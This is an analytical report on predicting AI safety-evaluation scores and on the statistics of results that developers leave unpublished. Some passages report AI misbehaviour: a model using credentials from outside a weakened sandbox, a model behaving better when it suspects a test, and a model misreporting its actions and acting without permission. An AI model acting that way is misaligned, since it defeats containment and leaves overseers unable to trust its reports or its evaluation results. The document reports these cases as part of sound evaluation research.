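Dangerous-capability evaluations should be easier to predict than behavioural ones, because they measure skills that mostly improve along with other skills. Ren and colleagues' results on weapons knowledge fit this. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, so capability explained between 66% and 77% of the variance in ranks. However, those tests are multiple-choice and resemble ordinary knowledge benchmarks. Capability may predict less well whether an agent can carry out a long attack.

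A developer can also change a dangerous capability deliberately. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the new model still made about five sixths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

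The case supports both sides of the argument. Most of the rise in hacking ability remained despite an attempt to prevent it, as one would expect if the ability depends largely on general skill. Yet if the removal left Kimi's other scores unchanged, an otherwise perfect predictor would have overestimated the hacking score by 9.5 points. That error is on the cautious side, but a developer that gave a model extra training in cyberattacks could raise its true score well above the prediction.

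Behavioural evaluations depend more directly on how a developer trains a model to act. Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is wrong, rose with capability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what a model does, got worse. They warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring each benchmark. Capability still explained 45% of the variance in sycophancy ranks, so behaviour isn't independent of it.

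In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the harmless training tasks rose for nearly every model as training continued. The share of harmful responses generally rose over the first two passes through the data and fell in later ones. By the end, it was higher than at the start for the smallest model, about the same for the two largest and lower for the remaining one. A rise in task accuracy was therefore not enough to tell whether a model had become more or less safe. These results rely on Llama Guard, so its errors on incoherent answers may account for part of the pattern.

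Wang, Han and colleagues adjusted models' safety ranks for capability and compared seven developers with at least three models each. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in a test of blackmail and leaking secrets, and 57% in jailbreak resistance. Chance would produce part of these shares because there were so few models per developer. Even so, the developer's name could be more useful than size or compute for predicting behaviour, perhaps because it reflects the company's approach to safety training.

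But models from the same developer can also differ greatly. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program contained. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2.

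A method that estimates a family's starting level from an earlier member, as Maia Polo and colleagues' does, would have predicted a rate near 39% for the new model, about 36 points too high. A prediction based on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 3.3%, would have been almost exactly right. Averaging the two would have given 21%, far from all three results. An analyst could not have used capability scores to choose between the two earlier models. To choose, the analyst would have needed to know what Anthropic had changed in training, and to have enough older models with the same change to estimate its effect.

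The drop may be partly due to the model behaving differently when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its tendency to notice tests is another factor in its behavioural scores. Maths and coding benchmarks would provide little information about that factor, since a model has no obvious reason to solve a problem differently when it suspects a test.

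## Why safety results are missing

Safety results are scarce even for the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the results that developers reported for seven leading models. Developers reported 36 of a possible 63 results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, which include StrongREJECT for jailbreak resistance and WMDP for weapons knowledge.

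Chinese developers publish even less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, nine of which had one by launch.

The methods described so far can work with many empty cells if the gaps depend only on data the analyst has. Whether the gaps meet this condition depends on how developers and testers decide which evaluations to run and which results to publish.

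### Three kinds of gap

An empty cell may mean that nobody ran the evaluation, that somebody ran it and kept the result private, or that the only result comes from a different version of the model or a different test setting.

A developer that has seen a bad score can withhold it because it is bad. If nobody has run the test, the developer can only guess the score when deciding whether to run it, but that guess may be good because the developer has tested earlier checkpoints and watched its own staff use the model. If it skips the test because of what it learned that way, the score's absence is related to what the score would have been, through information that outsiders don't have.

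Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of gap a cell contains. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the February 2026 version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Model Republic took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, an analyst who had copied Gemini 3 Pro's safety scores into Deep Think's row would have entered another model's results.

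SemiAnalysis's count has the same ambiguity. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese models, but the companies could have tested them privately. Another 13 models had some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model.

Differences in settings can matter as much as differences in version. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software that runs a test can move a score by more than five points. They keep one setting per model, usually the one its developer emphasises. They prefer the developer's release announcement to an independent leaderboard when sources disagree, while acknowledging that developers' own scores may be too favourable.

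A public result can also be missing from the table because nobody collected it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which builds summaries from the Every Eval Ever repository, warns that the repository is incomplete and that the missing results probably differ systematically from those it contains. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's raw table was only 7.6% full before they merged duplicates and dropped sparse rows and columns. Such a filter removes safety benchmarks that few developers report.

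### How testers choose what to run and publish

The table classifies six common reasons why scores are missing. As before, missing scores are MAR if their absence depends only on data the analyst has, and MNAR if it still depends on the unseen scores after accounting for those data. The last column compares the published scores with the missing ones.

| Reason for the gap | Classification | Published scores, compared with missing ones |
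|---|---|---|
| The test costs too much, or testers lack access | MAR if the table records what determined cost and access; otherwise often MNAR | Higher or lower |
| Few people use the model | MAR if recorded facts explain its popularity; otherwise often MNAR | Probably higher on dangerous capabilities |
| Testers run the test only when capability nears a threshold | MAR if the trigger is a published score; MNAR if it is a private one | More dangerous |
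| The developer expects a harmless result and skips the test | MAR if the expectation rests on published data; MNAR if it rests on private knowledge | More dangerous |
| The developer withholds a poor result | MNAR | Safer |
| Developers drop a benchmark that models have saturated | MAR if release date and other scores explain the decision; otherwise MNAR | Lower, which can mean safer or more dangerous |

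None of these causes leaves results missing completely at random (MCAR). Cost could do so if a tester with money for 20 evaluations drew 20 models by lottery, but testers normally pick models for a reason. Even when results are missing at random (MAR), meaning that the gaps depend only on recorded data, the plain average of the published scores can be badly wrong, though a regression on the recorded data can correct the error.

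An outside group without special access can run any test on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but only some tests on closed ones. Whether a model's weights are open is public, so results that are missing only because the weights are closed are missing at random (MAR). If a developer refuses access because it suspects the model would do badly, the results are missing not at random (MNAR), but outsiders can't tell this refusal from one made for other reasons.

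**Popularity.** Independent researchers mostly test the models that people use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that American models attracted the most third-party evaluations, followed by Chinese ones, and suggests that this is mainly because of popularity. It also notes that developers rarely report how much people use closed models. Capability scores can only partly stand in for popularity. If people choose a model because it rarely refuses requests, its popularity is related to refusal in a way that maths and coding scores don't capture.

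In its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in Model Republic, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means that published results come disproportionately from the most capable models. An analyst can adjust for the increase if it shows up in public benchmark scores, but not if the developer measured it only on an internal test.

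A developer may skip a test because it expects the model to be harmless, such as a biology test on a small model whose earlier checkpoint knew little biology. The European Union's code of practice allows similar reasoning in its exemption for "similarly safe" models. The skipped models would mostly have scored low, so replacing their missing scores with the average score of the tested models exaggerates the danger.

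**Withheld results.** Withholding a bad score makes untested models look safer than they are. All of a model's scores can also be missing because of a bad result. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it took actions without asking permission.

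OpenAI's head of safety systems described both problems to a newspaper, so the company did not hide them, and cancelling a release is a proper use of such tests. But a table of released models will still have no row for GPT-6.1 Astra. A predictor fitted to that table is trained mostly on models that passed their developers' tests, so its predictions may be unreliable for a checkpoint that hasn't been through those tests.

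**Saturation.** When nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes them and developers stop reporting it. The missing scores are then mostly high, so the published results understate how newer models would score. This makes newer models look less safe than they are if the benchmark tests refusal of harmful requests, but less dangerous than they are if it tests hacking skill. Whether a score is missing depends largely on the model's release date, but a developer may also drop the test after seeing its own model's score. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no established norms for when to retire a benchmark, which makes the timing hard to model.

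These decisions can raise or lower a published average. Suppose six models would score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a hacking test, for a true average of 35. If testers run it only on the three most capable models, the published average is 50. If they test all six and developers withhold the three highest scores, the average is 20. If testers skip the two weakest models and developers withhold the two highest scores, only 30 and 40 remain. The average is still 35, but the scores span 10 points instead of 50, so the models look more alike than they are.

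### What developers leave out of release reports

Reuel and colleagues did the first large-scale study of how reports on AI models cover the models' social impacts. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for its detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

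Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64. Companies' release reports alone averaged 0.56. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Developers' reports got a zero for every topic they left out, but the third-party average apparently counts only the topics each source covers. Otherwise, a study devoted to bias would get a zero on the other six topics and could average at most 0.43. Reuel and colleagues also found many of the third-party studies by searching for peer-reviewed work on these topics, which tends to be detailed.

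The changes over time don't have this problem, because they compare release reports with each other. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. These averages are noisy, since the 2022 figures come from four models and the most recent from 11. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reports by Google and Anthropic followed a similar trend.

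Ten interviews with model developers suggest why safety results are missing. One interviewee said companies don't report their environmental impact because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said their company considers bias but downplays it in the current political climate. The same interviewee said evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Concern about reputation can also lead to more testing. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported topic, and interviewees linked this to companies' worry about embarrassing outputs.

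These interviews are evidence of a motive for leaving things out, but the scores measure only how much detail a report contains. A developer that published a terrible result with a full explanation would get a 3. Nobody outside the companies knows the missing values, so the study can't show whether they are worse than the published ones.

A company's motive for withholding results doesn't determine whether they are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). An interviewee might say that a company withholds carbon emissions figures because it doesn't want to look bad. If the company stopped reporting emissions for all its models, whatever the figures, the gap depends on the developer and the date, which the table records, so it is MAR. If the company reports emissions only for its efficient models, the gap depends on the missing figures, so it is MNAR.

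The seven topics also overlap only partly with safety evaluation. Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports with groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. Developers may well treat a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons differently from a measurement of carbon emissions.

### Missing and selective reports on frontier models

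Developers of frontier models usually publish safety results in a system card or model card, a document that normally accompanies the release but sometimes comes late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, despite earlier public commitments, while advertising that the model led common benchmarks by meaningful margins. In the days after the release, an analyst would have had capability scores but no safety results from Google.

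The public may never see the results of outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms for groups that test OpenAI's models before release. These groups work under a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish. System cards contain agreed excerpts from their reports, and OpenAI makes the final decision on what to include. These terms let OpenAI select results, but they aren't evidence that it has hidden bad ones, and METR did publish its full report. Evaluators who test the released model independently can publish without approval, so their later results may be less selectively reported than those published on release day.

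Developers also vary greatly in how much they test and disclose. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, graded nine companies on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. The reviewers noted that xAI had no data on whether its models can automate AI research. The grades reflect how thoroughly companies assess their models, not how dangerous the models are. Differences between developers explain many of the missing results, but knowing who developed a model helps a predictor only if some of that developer's other models have results.

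Companies have also become less open about the facts that might explain the gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition set stricter criteria for several indicators and added companies it had not scored before. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, which the added companies can't explain.

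The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release. Compute affects both a model's capability and the cost of testing it, and usage measures its popularity. When companies keep these facts secret, as with undisclosed model sizes, results missing because of cost or popularity can be missing not at random (MNAR), even if nobody has withheld a bad result.

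### Choosing which version to report

Selection can also distort published scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish the score of whichever version they chose. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

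Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only because of independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score would then be about two standard deviations above the true value. The published score would be a real measurement of one version, and the bias would come entirely from leaving out the other 26 scores.

Chatbot Arena results are not direct evidence about safety scores, because they measure which answers people prefer. But a developer could bias a safety score in the same way without meaning to. If it runs a jailbreak test on 27 checkpoints, releases the one with the best score and reports that score in the system card, the score will probably overstate how well the model resists jailbreaks. Running the test again on the chosen checkpoint would remove the bias that comes from picking a lucky score.

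### Innocent explanations

Many safety results are missing for reasons other than hiding bad news. Reuel and colleagues conclude that there are no reliable methods for assessing privacy and labour conditions, so even developers who want to report on them struggle to. One interviewee mentioned a shortage of research staff. Stanford HAI adds that a universal fairness score is difficult because fairness depends on context, and a measure designed for a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks are easier to compare across models, so measurement difficulty is a weaker excuse for not reporting them.

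Developers also run many tests whose results could not be used in a public table. Stanford HAI says that leading companies evaluate safety internally and try to provoke bad behaviour, but rarely report results on shared benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed people who build safety benchmarks, and those working in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on adversarial testing, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. There were only five interviews, mostly about subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Still, they suggest that an empty cell in a public benchmark's column often means that the developer used a different test.

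Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis concentrate on reasoning, coding and maths, so they rarely supply the safety results that developers do not report.

A missing score can bias a predictor even when the developer had an honest reason to skip the test. If a developer skips a test because its private data suggest the model is safe, the score is missing not at random (MNAR). Rules that require developers to publish results, good or bad, would help more than good intentions. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a state bill on frontier AI, describes one such rule, under which the largest developers must publish a transparency report for every model they release. To be useful for a score matrix, the rule would also have to specify the evaluations, because a developer that chooses which tests to report can leave out the ones that went badly.

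## What non-random gaps do to the predictions, and the corrections

Most of the methods described so far fit the published scores and ignore why the others are missing. A short derivation gives Rubin's conditions for doing this safely and shows what goes wrong when developers withhold bad results.

### When the cause of the gaps drops out

Let $\theta$ stand for everything that describes the scores, such as factors, loadings and noise, and $\phi$ for everything that describes the decisions to run and publish evaluations. The analyst sees the published scores $Y_{\text{obs}}$ and the pattern of gaps $M$, but not the missing scores $Y_{\text{mis}}$. The likelihood of what the analyst sees therefore adds up over every value the missing scores could have had:

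$$L(\theta,\phi) = \int p(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}};\theta)\; p(M \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}};\phi)\; dY_{\text{mis}}$$

If the scores are missing at random (MAR), the second term is the same for every value of $Y_{\text{mis}}$, so it comes out of the integral:

$$L(\theta,\phi) = p(M \mid Y_{\text{obs}};\phi)\; p(Y_{\text{obs}};\theta)$$

Suppose also that $\theta$ and $\phi$ are separate, so that knowing one does not restrict the other. Then the first factor does not depend on $\theta$, and the analyst can estimate $\theta$ from the published scores alone. Statisticians call such gaps ignorable. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ overlap, ignoring the gaps is still valid but loses some information.

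If the scores are missing not at random (MNAR), the second term changes with $Y_{\text{mis}}$ and has to stay inside the integral. The analyst then has to estimate $\theta$ and $\phi$ together. *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* (2017) warns that this is hard, because the data often contain little information about $\phi$.

This result covers likelihood and Bayesian methods. Rubin also required the observed data to be "observed at random" for inferences based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, so plain averages and pairwise correlations can fail even under MAR. Lu and Copas proved a partial converse in *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability*. For the broad class of models with a complete density family, inference that ignores the gaps is valid only if the data are MAR.

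### A hundred models and selective publication

Suppose 100 models have taken a safety evaluation on which a higher score means safer behaviour. Half score 90 and half score 60. Developers publish a 90 with probability 0.9 and a 60 with probability 0.3, so on average they publish 45 of the 50 scores of 90 and 15 of the 50 scores of 60.

| Score | Models | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
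| 90 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 60 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The true mean is 75, but the published scores average 82.5 and the unpublished scores average 63.75. An analyst who fills the gaps with the published mean overstates the safety of the models with unpublished scores by 18.75 points on average.

The likelihood goes wrong in the same way. Let $\theta$ be the share of models that score 90. Ignoring the gaps, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^{45}(1-\theta)^{15}$, which peaks at 0.75 and gives a mean of 82.5. An analyst who knew the publication probabilities would add a factor for each of the 40 gaps:

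$$\theta^{45}(1-\theta)^{15}\,\big[0.1\,\theta + 0.7\,(1-\theta)\big]^{40}$$

The bracket is the chance that a model's score is missing. This likelihood peaks at 0.5, which gives the true mean of 75.

Weighting gives the same answer more simply. A score of 90 has a 0.9 chance of being published, so each published 90 counts as 1/0.9 models. A score of 60 has a 0.3 chance, so each published 60 counts as 1/0.3. The 45 published 90s then count as 50 models and the 15 published 60s also count as 50, which restores the mean of 75. Weighting also increases the variance, because 15 of the 60 published scores now carry half the total weight. The 60 scores together estimate the mean about as precisely as 45 equally weighted ones would.

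In practice the analyst doesn't know the two probabilities, because they depend on the scores and 40 of the scores are unseen. Even when the analyst does know them, very small probabilities make the weighted mean unreliable. If developers published each 60 with probability 0.02, one would appear on average, with a weight of 50. The weighted mean would be 75 with one published 60, 70 with two, and 90 with none, which has a 36% chance of happening. If developers never published a 60, the mean would always be 90, and weighting couldn't correct it because there would be no published 60 to weight.

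### Why hiding published scores can't reveal the error

Researchers usually test a predictor by hiding some published scores at random and predicting them. In the example, three quarters of the published scores are 90s, so a prediction of 82.5 is right on average for the hidden scores. Its median absolute error is 7.5 points on those scores and 22.5 on the unpublished ones.

The test can also favour the wrong predictor. By root-mean-square error, the published mean scores better on the test than 63.75, even though 63.75 is the best single value for the unpublished models.

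| Prediction for every model | Error on hidden published scores | Error on unpublished scores |
|---|---|---|
| 82.5 | 13.0 | 21.2 |
| 63.75 | 22.8 | 9.9 |

An analyst who chose between them by hiding some published scores and predicting them would pick the one with twice the error on the empty cells. A larger table would not help, because the hidden scores would still come from the published ones.

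Film and music recommendation has the same problem, and researchers have measured it. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked users of an online radio service to rate randomly selected songs. These ratings differed markedly from the ratings of songs that users had picked themselves. Many users also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Predictions for the random songs were significantly better when the predictor explicitly modeled the missing ratings.

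### Weighting by estimated probabilities

To apply weights to a whole score matrix, the analyst divides each squared error in the masked loss by that cell's observation probability $p_{ij}$:

$$\frac{1}{nq}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\frac{(y_{ij}-\hat y_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $q$ is the number of evaluations and $\Omega$ is the set of observed cells. Each cell enters the sum with probability $p_{ij}$, and its error is weighted by $1/p_{ij}$, so for any fixed set of predictions the expected value of the estimate is the average error over all the cells. This works only if every cell has some chance of being observed.

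Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, use the pattern of gaps, which is itself a complete table of ones and zeros, to estimate the probability that each cell is observed. They assume that the logits of these probabilities have an approximately low-rank structure. This is plausible for AI models if, for example, some developers publish a lot and others little, or if some publish coding results but not safety results. They also assume that cells are observed independently.

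Ma and Chen tested this on ratings of 300 coats by 290 users. They trained each predictor on ratings that users had chosen to give and tested it on randomly selected ones. Weighting lowered Soft-Impute's mean squared error by 6%, from 1.064 to 0.998, but it made two of the other methods they tried worse, one by 26%.

A table of AI models is also small for estimating these probabilities. If every cell in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix were equally likely to be observed, Ma and Chen's theorem would limit the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities to about 2.5. That limit guarantees nothing, because the squared error between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

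Mao, Wong and Chen (2018), in *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism*, use a similar method with two changes. They leave the average observation probability out of the penalty, because the penalty would otherwise pull every probability towards 50%, which is far too high for a sparse table. They also limit how extreme the probabilities can be. Before they applied this limit to a Yahoo dataset of 15,400 users and 1,000 songs, the largest estimated probability was about 24,000 times the smallest, so one rating could have counted about 24,000 times as much as another.

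They tested the predictions on a survey in which 5,400 of the users each rated ten more songs. The root-mean-square error was 1.038, compared with 1.382 for Soft-Impute. Limiting the probabilities made almost no difference on this dataset, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the method.

The pattern of gaps can reveal only some kinds of selection. In the 100-model example, the safety column contains 60 ones and 40 zeros. If the two groups of models have similar gaps everywhere else, the method cannot tell them apart and gives each model a probability of about 0.6. The weights are then equal, and the estimated mean stays at 82.5. The method would do better if the models that score 60 also had unusually many gaps in other safety columns.

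Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, let the probability of observing a cell depend on the cell's underlying value. They fill every gap with a zero, so a cell's expected value becomes its score times its observation probability. In the example, that is 81 for the safer models and 18 for the others. A low-rank fit to the filled table estimates these products, and a second low-rank fit to the pattern of gaps estimates the probabilities. Dividing the products by the probabilities recovers the scores of 90 and 60. The fits need many columns to average out the randomness, so the single column in the example would not be enough.

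In simulations with 500 rows and columns and rank four, this correction cut the mean squared error from 0.060 to 0.007. With 100 rows and columns and rank seven, the error was 0.123, more than a third of the variance of the entries. The method also assumes that a single function relates a score's value to its chance of being published throughout the table. Developers have little reason to treat a poor maths score and a poor jailbreak score the same way, so an analyst would probably need a separate function for safety results and would have far fewer cells to fit it to.

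### Modelling the scores and the gaps together

Instead of weighting the published scores, Sportisse and colleagues write down a model of publication and fit it along with the low-rank table. The chance that a score $y$ in column $j$ is missing follows a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{missing} \mid y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(y-b_j)}}$$

The sign of $a_j$ determines whether high or low scores tend to be missing, and its size determines how sharply the chance that a score is missing changes with the score. That chance is one half when the score equals $b_j$. The fitting algorithm, a version of expectation maximisation, draws plausible values for each missing score using both the low-rank prediction and the fact that the score is missing. It then refits the table and the curves to the completed data, and repeats both steps.

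In the 100-model example, knowing that a score is missing changes the prediction. Without that knowledge, a model's score is equally likely to be 90 or 60. A 90 goes missing with probability 0.1 and a 60 with probability 0.7, so by Bayes' rule a missing score is a 60 with probability 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. The expected value of a missing score is therefore 63.75, which equals the actual mean of the missing scores.

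Sportisse and colleagues simulated tables with 100 rows and 20 columns, in which ten columns had gaps that depended on the missing values. Their method predicted the missing values better than Soft-Impute at all three noise levels. It took 13 minutes per table, compared with 0.05 seconds for Soft-Impute. They chose each method's penalty using the true values, which an analyst would not have, so the errors in practice would be larger.

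They also tried a faster method that adds yes-or-no columns to the table to mark which scores are missing, then fits factors to all the columns together. It took about three seconds and beat Soft-Impute when ten columns had selective gaps, but not when only one or two did. A score matrix with a few safety columns among many capability columns looks more like the case with one or two.

Joint models can estimate selection from published scores only because they assume a shape for the full set of scores. If an analyst assumes a symmetrical distribution and the published scores include hardly any low values, the fitted model attributes the shortage to withheld results, when perhaps few AI models score badly. Sportisse and colleagues found that their method still worked when the true curve was probit instead of logistic. These curves are very similar, however, so the test provides little evidence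 about how well the method works when publication depends on something else entirely.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a Heckman model to real AI benchmark results and had serious problems. This model, a standard method in economics, jointly fits one equation for the score and another for whether a paper reports it. The key quantity is the correlation $\rho$ between the unexplained parts of the two equations. A positive $\rho$ means that papers tend to report a result when it is better than their other results would suggest.

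The data came from Papers with Code, a public collection of results from machine-learning papers. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of $\rho$ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a well-known sign that the data can't determine $\rho$. The other estimates included 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. The paper presents these results as a warning about the method, not as estimates of selective reporting.

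There was no instrument, meaning something that affects whether a result gets reported but not the result itself. The paper suggests page limits at conferences and the release dates of datasets. For safety evaluations, a new law that forced some developers to publish might work as an instrument, if those developers did not also change how they trained their models.

### Building a substitute from similar models

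Causal matrix completion treats running an evaluation as a treatment and estimates the score a model would have received on an evaluation that was never run. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) estimates one missing cell at a time.

1. Find other models that have a score on the missing evaluation, and a set of evaluations on which those models and the target model all have scores. These are the anchor models and anchor evaluations.
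2. Apply the singular value decomposition to the anchor models' scores on the anchor evaluations, and keep only the large factors to reduce noise.
3. Find the weights on the anchor models that best reproduce the target model's scores on the anchor evaluations.
4. Apply the same weights to the anchor models' scores on the missing evaluation.

In this invented example, models A and B are the anchors.

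| | Coding | Maths | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Target model | 60 | 65 | ? |

A weighted combination of models can match the target even if no single model resembles it. Here, half of A's scores plus half of B's gives the target's 60 and 65, so the predicted score on the safety evaluation is half of 80 plus half of 50, or 65.

This method needs no observation probabilities, and it allows a cell's chance of being observed to be zero. It also allows gaps to depend on each other, as when a developer withholds a whole group of results at once.

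In exchange, the method needs strong assumptions about the scores. The target model's factors must be a weighted combination of the anchor models' factors, and the missing evaluation's loadings must be a weighted combination of the anchor evaluations' loadings. Given the factors, the decision to publish must also be independent of the noise in the score. Agarwal and colleagues call this last assumption "fundamentally untestable".

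They compared the method with a weighted version of Soft-Impute on simulated tables without noise. When some cells had no chance of being observed and the gaps depended on each other, their method had the lowest average error, although its accuracy varied more between simulations. *Causal Matrix Completion* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that weighted methods performed about as well in its experiments as the same methods without weights.

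Anchors would be hard to find in a table of AI models. Each anchor model needs scores on all the anchor evaluations and on the evaluation being predicted, but complete blocks in such tables are small, and few would include a rare safety evaluation. With equal numbers of anchor models and anchor evaluations, the slowest-shrinking term in the error bound is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so halving the term requires about 16 times as many of each.

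### Which kinds of selection can be corrected

All these corrections depend on how much of a score comes from shared factors. In the notation used earlier, leaving out the features, a score is

$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + u_i v_j^\top + e_{ij}$$

The factor term $u_i v_j^\top$ also shows up in the model's other scores. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is specific to this evaluation and includes luck in the run, the tester's settings, and any real behaviour that no other evaluation in the table measures.

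Suppose the gap between 90 and 60 in the 100-model example comes entirely from a shared safety factor, and three other safety evaluations, with published scores for every model, separate the two groups cleanly. A predictor can then learn from the published results that models strong on this factor score 90 and weak ones score 60. It predicts every unpublished score correctly and estimates the mean as 75. Selective publication doesn't bias the predictions here, because models with the same level of the factor have the same score whether or not it was published.

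Now suppose the 30-point difference appears only in this evaluation, and the two groups look alike in every other column. A predictor cannot tell them apart, so it gives all the unpublished models 82.5. Synthetic nearest neighbours would make the same mistake. So would weights estimated from the pattern of gaps, if that pattern is also the same for both groups.

Most real evaluations lie somewhere in between. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, and developers publish only scores above the average. Among models that are average on the shared factor, published scores are on average about 10 points higher than unpublished ones if the factor's correlation with the evaluation is 0.9, and about 23 points higher if it is 0.2. Safety evaluations often share little with the other columns, so selective publication can distort their predictions more.

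Simulations fit this account. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee also tested a nuclear-norm method that does not use observation probabilities. On a low-rank table without noise, it recovered the missing values almost perfectly, even though publication depended on those values. The scores had no peculiar part, so the factors determined every missing one. Sportisse and colleagues note that MAR and MNAR differ little in a rank-one table, because the other columns contain nearly all the information about the missing value.

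If the same factors affect both the scores and the gaps, the gaps can even improve the predictions. In *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion*, Jedra, Mann and colleagues (2023) used the pattern of gaps to work out which users and items were similar, then predicted missing values from similar pairs. On more than a million interactions with a smartphone lock screen, their mean squared error was 28 times smaller than a standard method's. The lock-screen software chose what to show users partly according to their interests, so the gaps held a lot of information about those interests. A developer's pattern of unreported safety results may be informative too, but a table with a hundred rows is unlikely to produce such a large gain.

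Safety results are hardest to predict when they surprised the developer. Suppose a model does well on every published safety test but scores 60 on a new jailbreak test, and the developer withholds that score. The score is worth knowing because the other results don't predict it, but for the same reason, a predictor that relies on those results will get it wrong and estimate about 85.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

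An analyst can't determine how strong the selection is by finding a better-fitting model of publication. The 100-model table shows 45 scores of 90, 15 scores of 60 and 40 gaps. Even if only those two scores are possible, all of these explanations would produce exactly that table on average.

| Models that truly score 90 | Chance of publishing a 90 | Chance of publishing a 60 | True mean | Mean of unpublished scores |
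|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 27% | 73.5 | 60 |
| 50 | 90% | 30% | 75 | 63.75 |
| 75 | 60% | 60% | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 85 | 53% | 100% | 85.5 | 90 |

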